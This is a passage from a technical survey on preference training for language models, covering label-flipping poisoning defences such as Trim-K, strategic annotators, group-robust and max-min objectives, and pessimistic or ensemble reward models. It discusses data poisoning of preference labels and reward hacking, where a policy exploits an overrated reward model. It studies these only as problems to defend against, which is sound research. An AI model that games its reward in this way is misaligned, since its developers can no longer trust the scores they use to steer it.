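Trimming and R3M both treat a badly fitted label as suspicious. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 work on DPO. They assume an attacker reverses at most $K$ labels and does not change the prompts or answers. They study models whose preference for one answer over another is linear in fixed features. In such a model, reversing a label shifts the gradient for that pair by $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The size of the shift does not depend on which answer the annotator chose, so a defender can calculate it before training, without guessing which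 labels are false.

Yang and colleagues' method Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible shifts, and a softer version keeps them with reduced weights. All ten labels on our example pair have the same score, so Trim-K keeps or removes them together unless the cutoff falls among them. If it keeps them, the model still fits 0.90. Yang and colleagues judge success by how close the trained model is to the one DPO would have learned from the clean data, in which sincere minority labels have full weight. Their defence therefore does not treat dissent as a sign of an attack, but Trim-K does remove the pairs whose answers differ most, which may include pairs on the questions that divide people most.

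The guarantee requires $K$ to be at least the true number of flips, and a larger $K$ loses more sound data. In the main tests, an attacker reversed 30% of the labels on 160,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured each model's divergence from the one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest possible shifts, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018.

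Trim-K helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular target policy. The divergence was 0.130 with only a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and 0.118 with trimming added. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

### Why ordinary training rewards exaggeration

Annotators can misreport their preferences strategically without breaking any rules, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one incentive to do so. When annotators differ in ways the model cannot observe, preference training in effect ranks answers by a Borda count, which gives an answer points for every alternative it beats. An annotator can then help their favourite answer by ranking its strongest rival lower than they honestly would.

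*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about exaggeration. It applies to training that pools everyone's labels, where each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model and the finished system chooses between answers at random, using its fitted probabilities. If an annotator labels as if all their reward differences were $\nu$ times as large as they are, their benefit from the finished system keeps rising with $\nu$, so any exaggeration benefits them more than honest labelling.

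For example, the tenth annotator may prefer B only slightly and honestly choose it 55% of the time on comparisons like this one. Choosing B every time instead raises its share of the pooled labels by 4.5 percentage points. If all annotators always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, they cannot exaggerate how strong their preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training gives annotators no reason to misreport in that limit.

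The result doesn't imply that every consistent annotator is manipulating, because someone who checks their work carefully and always picks the answer they slightly prefer produces the same labels as someone who exaggerates. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a similar problem when they define misreporting as labelling according to a different reward function, partly to distinguish it from annotators correcting their own random slips.

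### A median that limits exaggeration

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better than to label honestly, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences lack this property, and that under one of them a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Their alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

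1. It fits a separate reward function to each annotator's labels, with a weight for each known feature of an answer.
2. It builds a confidence region around each annotator's weights.
3. For each feature, it takes the median weight across annotators, and repeats this for all the weights that the confidence regions allow.
4. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

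Suppose nine annotators value A above B by 0.2, and the tenth values B above A by 0.2 but labels as if the difference were 3. The exaggeration moves the average from 0.16 in favour of A to 0.12 in favour of B, but the median stays at 0.2 in favour of A.

But if the tenth annotator really does prefer B by 3, the labels and the median stay the same, even though B would now give the ten people more total benefit. Annotators gain nothing by exaggerating because the median does not reflect how strongly they feel.

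The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of labels per annotator. The proof also requires each annotator's comparisons to be varied enough to reveal their weights on all features. It assumes rewards are linear in those features and that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Real answers often violate the last condition, since it is hard to make an answer both shorter and more thorough.

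Without that condition, strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, or a tenth for ten annotators. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that if a deterministic voting rule can choose among three or more outcomes and nobody can gain by lying, one voter must dictate the result. Average welfare can then be low because that voter's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, even when the voter's close second is everyone else's favourite.

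With the condition, their bound on the lost welfare is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. If the number of annotators doubles, each must supply four times as many labels to keep the second term constant, which means eight times as much data in total. That is a poor match for datasets in which thousands of people each judge a few pairs.

The first term is supposed to vanish as more annotators join because, according to a lemma in the proof, the median approaches the average. This is true if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. If nine in ten people prefer A by 0.2 and one in ten sincerely prefers B by 3, the average favours B and the median favours A, however many people take part. The welfare guarantee can therefore fail when a small minority has strong preferences.

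### Limiting influence to a group's share

Another approach is to limit how much any annotator or group can gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, in which the system answers each question as one randomly chosen annotator would. Lying cannot help an annotator, because their report matters only when the system draws them. For our ten annotators, the system would write A nine times out of ten and B once. The welfare loss can be unlimited when a small group cares intensely and the majority hardly cares. However, it was limited in the four datasets of human choices examined in the study.

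Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a looser requirement. The probability that the system gives a group's favourite answer should stay below a limit that rises with the group's share of the population, no matter how the group misreports. Standard reward-based training without a penalty for departing from the reference model violates any such limit, because a group with 51% of the votes on two answers gets its choice every time. Developers who use such a limit don't have to decide whether an annotator is sincere, because the same limit applies to honest and false reports.

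### Can a group gain by appearing badly served?

A worst-group objective gives extra weight to the group that fares worst, so a group may benefit from appearing to fare badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest reward anyone receives. In their example, a compromise answer is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, and an alternative is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. With honest labels, the method picks the compromise. If the first annotator labels as if the compromise were worthless, the method picks the alternative, and the first annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

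The earlier example does not apply directly to group-robust DPO because it compares the groups' losses, not their rewards. The following two-group case is an inference from the objective, not a published result. It assumes that the model must fit one probability for both groups.

On a single comparison, the fitted probability is the middle value among 0.50 and the shares of the two groups that chose A. A group therefore cannot pull the fit further towards its own side by reporting a more extreme share.

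Under a worst-case objective, a group can gain influence by labelling some comparisons at random. Suppose two groups label two comparisons. On the first, 90% of both groups prefer A. On the second, 90% of group 1 prefer A and 90% of group 2 prefer B. With honest labels, the model's fitted probability of A is 0.90 on the first and 0.50 on the second. If group 2 labels the first comparison at random, its loss rises because no model can fit random labels well, and the objective gives that group about 60% of the weight on both comparisons. The fitted probability of A then falls to 0.66 on the first and 0.42 on the second, which moves the second result toward group 2's preference.

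DPO magnifies the small move from 0.50 to 0.42. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, the trained model would write B about 96% of the time on the second comparison. It would still almost always write A on the first, as both groups want. Under the average loss with groups of equal size, the random labels would have left the second comparison at 0.50.

To do this on purpose, the members of group 2 would have to coordinate and know how the developer trains the model. But the objective would also give them extra weight if they had merely labelled the first comparison carelessly.

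## What does training for the worst-off group assume about groups?

A worst-group objective protects groups of people instead of individual labels, so someone must first decide who belongs together. If nine annotators prefer A and a tenth prefers B, treating the tenth as a group of one makes that preference count as much as the other nine combined. If all ten are one group, the objective is the average loss again, and the tenth label gets no protection.

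### Any mixture of predefined groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied worst-group training for classifiers of images and text. The approach, called group DRO, treats the data as a mixture of $K$ known groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_K$. Its ambiguity set contains every other mixture of the same groups:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g P_g \;:\; \alpha_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g} \alpha_g = 1\Big\}.$$

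The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest component. The worst case therefore puts all the weight on one group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

The worst-group objective has no radius to choose, and its formula does not include group size. In one of the datasets, 56 of the 4,795 training examples were pictures of waterbirds against a land background. These pictures supply about 1% of the terms in the average loss, but the worst-group objective can depend on them alone.

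Each of these groups combined a correct label with a clue that could mislead a classifier, because a classifier may learn to recognise water instead of waterbirds. The groups did not represent people's opinions. Every picture had one right label, so a good enough classifier could satisfy every group.

A large network can also memorise its training data, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the worst-group objective little to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or penalised large parameters. With early stopping, models trained on the worst-group objective reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group for birds, compared with 60.0% for the best models trained on the average loss. The corresponding figures were 88.3% and 41.1% for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and 77.7% and 66.0% for judging whether two sentences agree. Average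 accuracy was one to four percentage points lower with the worst-group objective.

Preference data can be less accommodating, since two groups may look at the same pair of answers and want opposite things.

### Group-robust DPO

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* applies the same ambiguity set to DPO. If $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the preference pairs from group $g$, the objective is

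$$\min_\pi \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g).$$

The algorithm starts with a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

1. It draws a preference pair at random from the whole dataset.
2. It multiplies the weight of that pair's group by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$ and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Here $\ell$ is the loss on the pair, $\eta$ is a step size, $N_g$ is the number of pairs from the group and $N$ is the total.
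3. It updates the model on the pair, with the gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws a pair from a small group. Suppose one group supplied 90% of the data and has a constant loss of 0.3, and the other supplied 10% and has a constant loss of 0.7. With $\eta = 0.01$ and equal starting weights, the smaller group's weight rises to about 0.60 after 100 steps and 0.88 after 500. At a weight of 0.60, each of its labels counts 13.5 times as much as a label from the larger group.

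The method also adds the group's identity to the prompt, as an index or a short description. If the nine annotators who prefer A are in group 1 and the tenth, who prefers B, is in group 2, the model receives a different prompt for each group. It can learn to write A for group 1 and B for group 2, so neither group has to compromise.

With enough data, capacity and training, the average loss would lead to the same model as the worst-group loss. The group weights matter when the model has not learned every group equally well, and the worst group may be the hardest to learn. The researchers also considered applying the worst-group rule later, when the language model maximises the reward, and found that it makes no difference there because the best policy for each group's prompts is the same with or without the rule.

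An earlier version of *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* uses simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons to separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of how hard it is to learn. It compares group-robust training with ordinary training and with a simpler correction that weights each pair inversely to the size of its group. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction came fairly close to group-robust training. When they were the same size but one was harder to learn, the simpler correction had no effect, while group-robust training still lowered the worst group's error. Group-robust training offers little if the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and it often improves the worst group's results at the expense of the average or the best group.

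### Preferences from five countries

The main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,554 survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each option. The researchers trained Gemma 2B on data from Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712), using the worst-group version of IPO. IPO is a relative of DPO that trains the model towards a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening the gap indefinitely.

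Over five runs, group-robust training lowered the worst group's loss and raised its accuracy compared with ordinary IPO. The gain in accuracy appears to be a few percentage points, judging by the scale of the charts. The losses of the five groups also became more equal.

Groups 2 and 5 did worst, and the model was already least accurate on their answers before preference training. If the group numbers follow the paper's list of countries, these groups are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so the problem was probably not a shortage of examples. The researchers conclude that these groups' answers were harder for the underlying language model to classify.

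The experiment treats each country as if its people agreed. For every question, the country's most popular option became the preferred answer and another option, picked at random, became the rejected one. If 40% of a country's respondents chose one option and 35% chose another, the first is always labelled as preferred. The stated goal was to match each country's distribution of opinion, but the labels discard that distribution. The method can protect Egypt from being outweighed by Japan, but it doesn't protect Egyptians who disagree with the most common Egyptian answer.

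### One policy for every group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. The paper proves a lower bound on the gap between this shared reward and a group's own reward. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

The test used annotators simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers from two groups, a single reward model ranked 70.4% of one group's test pairs correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

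MaxMin-RLHF does not need to know the groups in advance, only how many there are. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their labels most probable, refits each reward model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. It then looks for the policy

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

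At each step of this search, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group. *MPO* (2025) relates the objective to an older method that maximises a weighted sum of several rewards, with the weights given in advance. MaxMin-RLHF instead uses the least favourable weights.

Unlike group-robust DPO, MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy that answers everybody in the same way, so the groups compete. Suppose each of the ten annotators gets a reward of 1 for their favourite answer and 0 for the other. The table ignores the penalty for leaving the reference model and assumes that group-robust DPO has learned both groups' preferences fully:

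| Training | Reward for each of the nine | Reward for the tenth | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, highest average reward | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| One policy, highest minimum reward (MaxMin-RLHF) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group named in the prompt (group-robust DPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF writes A half the time and B half the time, and would do the same if 99 people preferred A. People disagree on moral grounds about whether max-min rules should impose such a loss on the majority. The majority loses less if a compromise exists. For example, if both groups gave a third answer a reward of 0.7, the policy would always write that answer.

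In the first experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a compromise could satisfy both groups. In their GPT-2 data, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because a review can easily be both, this experiment does not show what happens when one group's gain is the other's loss.

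A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and 60 simulated annotators divided equally between two groups. After four rounds, the method had assigned every annotator to the right group. The researchers compared the trained models with the original on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Across three pairs of groups, models trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original 54.5% to 60.0% of the time for every group. Models trained with a single reward on data split ten to one between the groups won only 45% to 46% of the time for the smaller group.

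That comparison overstates MaxMin-RLHF's advantage, because its own annotators came in equal numbers from each group. A single reward trained on equally divided data had win rates of 52.0% to 54.0% for the same groups, compared with 55.6% to 60.0% for MaxMin-RLHF. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

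### What the groups have to be like

Worst-group training assumes that the groups are known or recoverable, that members of each group agree with one another, that their labels are honest, that losses or rewards are comparable across groups, and that even the smallest group supplies enough data.

Group-robust DPO needs a group for every preference pair, and its prompts must still name a group when people use the finished model. A user who belongs to two groups may therefore get different answers depending on which one the prompt mentions. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this, but it can recover groups only from annotators who have labelled enough pairs to reveal a pattern. If the ten annotators had each labelled one pair, two reward models would sort them into nine who chose A and one who chose B. If that one annotator chose B by mistake, the method would have created a group from the mistake and let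 that group determine half the answers.

Agreement within groups matters because disagreement raises a group's loss by an amount that training cannot remove. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, their DPO loss is at least $\log 2$ (about 0.69), which is also every group's starting loss. The worst-group loss then cannot fall below its starting value, so the model already minimises the objective before DPO training starts. In practice, the model would learn something about the other groups before most of the weight moved to the divided one. But the extra weight would be wasted, since a single answer cannot satisfy both halves of that group. Smaller groups might each be more united, but dividing people further leaves less data for each group.

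The previous section showed how a group can gain weight by labelling some comparisons at random. An outsider can also exploit the weighting by falsely claiming to belong to the group. In the example where each label from the smaller group counted 13.5 times as much as one from the larger group, an annotator from the larger group would have much more influence by posing as a member of the smaller one.

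Comparing rewards across groups is a problem because preference labels reveal only differences between rewards. As the 2026 version of *SharedRep-RLHF* points out, the labels determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, so they cannot by themselves show which group has the lowest reward.

### When the worst-off group is small

A small group still has little data, even when the objective ignores group size. Sagawa and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data for the smallest group of bird pictures, but by only 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, they added $C/\sqrt{N_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $N_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The amount added for a group of 100 examples is ten times the amount for a group of 10,000, so small groups get more weight in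 training than their training loss alone would give them.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) found a similar problem in MaxMin-RLHF. They repeated the film-review experiment, varying the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. The smaller the minority's share, the worse the trained model served it, and the two groups reached rough parity only at about 20%.

The likely cause is that MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's labels alone. The bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_g}$, where $N_g$ is the number of labels from group $g$. A group that supplied 1% of 10,000 labels has 100, so its error bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. If that group also has the lowest reward, the policy is trained mostly on the least reliable reward model.

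SharedRep-RLHF adds a layer of features that all the groups share. It learns these features from everybody's labels, then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset, not the size of the group. This bound is too optimistic for very small groups, because a group's weights can be learned only from its own members' labels.

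They tested the method on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. In the first task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. In the second, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, with 20% of each group's score for correctness. The table shows the minority's average score, on a scale where a policy trained with the true rewards reached 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics:

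| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On reviews, the minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell steadily as the minority got smaller, and sharing features helped at every size. On mathematics, however, MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a minority of 5% than with one of 1%, and it beat SharedRep-RLHF at 15% and 20%. One plausible reason is that shared features help when a group has very little data but hurt once there is enough data to learn that group's preferences separately. Both tasks were also designed so that the groups had a preference in common. A minority that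 shares little with the majority would probably benefit less from shared features.

### Gains for one group without losses for another

Models that adapt to individual users can also work less well for people with unusual tastes. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) examined three existing methods for personalised reward models, which take information about the user as well as the prompt and answer. With all three, accuracy was lower for users whose preferences were rare in the training data. Adding information about the user does not make up for having few examples of what such users like.

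Their goal is a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group does better than under a baseline model and no group does worse. Unlike a max-min rule, this criterion compares each group only with itself, so losses need not be comparable between groups. But it depends on the baseline. Even if the baseline serves the majority much better, a change that helps the minority by 20 percentage points and hurts the majority by one does not qualify.

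PAFO first trains a reward model on all the data, which mostly learns the majority's preferences. It then makes a specialist for each minority group by training a copy of this model further on that group's data. Finally, it trains a single model on the original labels and the appropriate specialist's prediction for each preference pair. The final model doesn't need a group label, but it still uses the user's identity and past choices.

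The researchers tested PAFO on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. In DSP, they gave each user one of five types of preference. Three types had 5% of the users each, and the other two had 25% and 60%. The table shows the share of preference pairs that each model ranked correctly:

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority (%) | Personal-LLM, majority (%) | DSP, minority (%) | DSP, majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
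| Standard | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Personalised | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Extra weight for minorities | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

PAFO improved on the personalised model for both groups in both datasets, whereas giving minorities extra weight lowered accuracy for the DSP majority by about two percentage points. Most of the gain over the standard model came from personalisation, which raised minority accuracy on DSP by 38 points before PAFO added another five. Personalisation reduces competition in the same way that naming the group in the prompt does, because the model can give the same answer a high reward for one user and a low reward for another. On Personal-LLM, PAFO was still nearly 12 points less accurate for the minority than the specialist was.

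The minority in Personal-LLM consists of the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among the others. They are grouped together because few people share their tastes, but they may not share tastes with one another. The group's average can therefore rise while some of its members become worse off.

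## Whose preferences does a pessimistic reward model discount?

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those that annotators compared. If it overrates such answers, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards them. The measured reward then keeps rising while the answers get worse, a failure called overoptimisation or reward hacking. A common remedy is pessimism, which lowers an answer's reward where the estimate is uncertain, so that the language model gains less from scores that may be overestimates.

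The ambiguity set now contains reward functions instead of populations. A single reward estimate can be a poor guide because annotators made too few comparisons, or because people want different things. Researchers developed most of the pessimistic methods to address the shortage of comparisons.

### Confidence sets around one true reward

Suppose annotators compared answer A with a standard answer 900 times, and answer B with the same standard answer only once. If B won, its estimated reward may be very high, and a language model optimized for estimated reward will write B. A pessimistic method scores each answer by the lower end of its rewards across all reward functions that are plausible given the labels, which removes most of B's advantage.

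Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave an early theoretical case for this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With probability $1-\delta$, the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ then satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\theta^\star$ contains the true weights, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is a constant. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the error counts only in directions in which the compared answers differed. In other directions the estimate can be badly wrong without violating the bound. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that trusts the estimate falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large $n$ is. Under the same conditions, the shortfall of a pessimistic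 policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their words, pessimism "discounts actions that are less represented in the observed dataset".

There is only one $\theta^\star$, so disagreement between people does not widen the confidence set for long. If 1,000 annotators split nine to one for A over B, the estimated reward difference is 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.0 to 2.4. Someone who prefers B has a negative reward difference, well outside this interval. More labels from the same population narrow the interval further.

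Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, make the discount explicit. They give each answer its own interval, $\hat r(x,y) \pm \kappa(x,y)$, and the worst case is always the lower end. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

An answer's penalty depends on $\kappa$, which is calculated from a network that links the answers annotators compared. The strength of each link is the number of times they compared the two answers. An answer with few or weak links gets a large penalty. But if every answer to a prompt has the same $\kappa$, the penalty cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. So a topic is not penalized merely because few annotators covered it. Pessimism changes the model's choice only when some answers to a prompt are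 more uncertain than others.

### A reward model trained to doubt its own favourites

PET, from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, builds the caution into the reward model itself. It fine-tunes an ordinary reward model $r$ to solve

$$\min_r \; \big[V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + c\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ samples several answers and keeps the one $r$ scores highest, $V_r$ is a policy's average reward according to $r$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the preference pairs. The first term lowers the scores of the answers $\pi_r$ keeps, relative to the scores of a reference model's answers. The second term, with weight $c$, stops the scores from falling so far that they contradict the labels.

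The theorem behind PET assumes that one true reward produced the labels and that the reward model's class contains it, which Xu and colleagues note is a standard assumption in the field. This assumption can fail when a minority consistently disagrees, however flexible the network. Suppose nine annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the tenth ranks them C, B, A. Each pair then splits nine to one. A single Bradley-Terry reward that fits the splits for A over B and B over C must put A above B by 2.2 and B above C by 2.2. It therefore puts A above C by 4.4, which predicts a split of 81 to one instead of nine to one. No single reward function fits all three votes, so the theorem does not apply to these ten people.

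The guarantee also compares PET only with policies whose answers the dataset covers, so it does not extend to a policy that would suit people whose preferred answers never appeared in the data.

In the experiments, PET did prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained Pythia-1B to summarise posts, and another language model compared its summaries with human ones. The table shows how often the trained model won, with and without the usual penalty for leaving the reference model:

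| Reward model | With the penalty (%) | Without the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| PET | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Without the penalty, training collapsed on the ordinary reward model but not on PET. However, PET's best result is barely above the ordinary reward model's, so most of the benefit is that developers can drop the penalty.

### Ensembles that differ only by random seed

Another way to find uncertain scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for an answer: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. One faulty model can raise the mean, but the minimum overestimates an answer only if every model does.

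The researchers trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for people, labelling the training data and judging the results. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the initial model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

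Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate real annotators, who often disagree about 25% of the time. All the simulated disagreement was therefore error. Real disagreement might not show up in such an ensemble at all. Five models trained on the same nine-to-one vote for A over B should all score A about 2.2 higher. Because their scores agree, neither taking the minimum nor penalizing variance lowers A's score to account for the tenth annotator's dissent.

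Other ensemble methods have the same aim. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a cheaper ensemble whose members share most of their parameters. It uses the minimum because that rule is better suited to reducing epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, worry that the minimum alone is too conservative, so they maximise a mixture:

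$$\lambda\, J_{\hat r}(\pi) + (1-\lambda) \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J_r(\pi).$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward under $r$, minus the penalty for moving away from the initial model. The nominal reward $\hat r$ comes from whichever part of Yan and colleagues' reward model is most confident about the answer, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains the alternatives. They assume a "golden" reward that nobody can observe. They list disagreement between annotators as one reason reward models don't match it, and report that their human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time. A user with unusual tastes therefore counts as a source of imperfection in the reward model.

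### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

All three of Coste's rules follow from the worst-case problem that Hahami and colleagues pose for uncertain rewards. If $p$ is the distribution of possible rewards for a single answer, such as the scores from an ensemble, and the adversary can replace it with $Q$, the answer's reward becomes

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}.$$

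This is the identity behind KLDPO and Dr. DPO again. Setting the score $f$ to $-r$ and the temperature $T$ to $\beta$, then changing the sign, gives

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big], \qquad Q(r) \propto p(r)\, e^{-r/\beta}.$$

The adversary moves weight towards low scores, and it can move more when $\beta$ is smaller. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ to set the penalty on the language model for moving away from its reference, although the two values could differ.

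When $\beta$ is very large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1 - r/\beta$. Its average is then about $1 - \mu/\beta$, where $\mu$ is the mean score, and the formula returns $\mu$. When $\beta$ is very small, the lowest score dominates. If that score is $m$ and there are $K$ models, the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ lies between $e^{-m/\beta}/K$ and $e^{-m/\beta}$, so

$$m \le \tilde r \le m + \beta \log K,$$

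and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. Between these extremes, a series expansion gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \dots,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores. The first two terms are the variance penalty, and they are exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, of which eight give an answer a high score and two flag it as suspect. If the high score is 1 and the low score is 0, the mean is 0.8, the variance is 0.16, and the rules give these rewards:

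| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance penalty | Adversary's weight on the two models that flag the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 | over 99% |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a reward lower than any of the ten models' scores, so no reweighting of the models could produce it. The approximation fails because scores that cluster at two values are far from normally distributed, and groups of people with opposite tastes would produce such clusters.

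Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five models.

They also derive a version with the opposite signs, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian argument with no adversary. In that version, uncertainty raises the reward. They prefer the pessimistic version because it counters reward hacking.

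### The same minimum as a safeguard and as a moral rule

The formula takes the minimum of the ten models' scores, whatever the models represent. If they differ only by random seed, at most one score can be right, and two low scores among eight high ones are a sign that the high ones may be an accident. Using the minimum protects everyone from a possible mistake. If each model instead represents a tenth of the population, all ten scores can be right, because eight groups like the answer and two don't. More data will not remove that disagreement. Using the minimum is then an egalitarian rule, related to MaxMin-RLHF, and a developer who applies it knowingly gives up something that most people want.

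Applied to groups, the formula also treats an objection differently from a wish. The table shows three answers at $\beta = 0.1$:

| Scores from ten groups | Mean | Exact formula | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight give 1, two give 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Two give 1, eight give 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| All give 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

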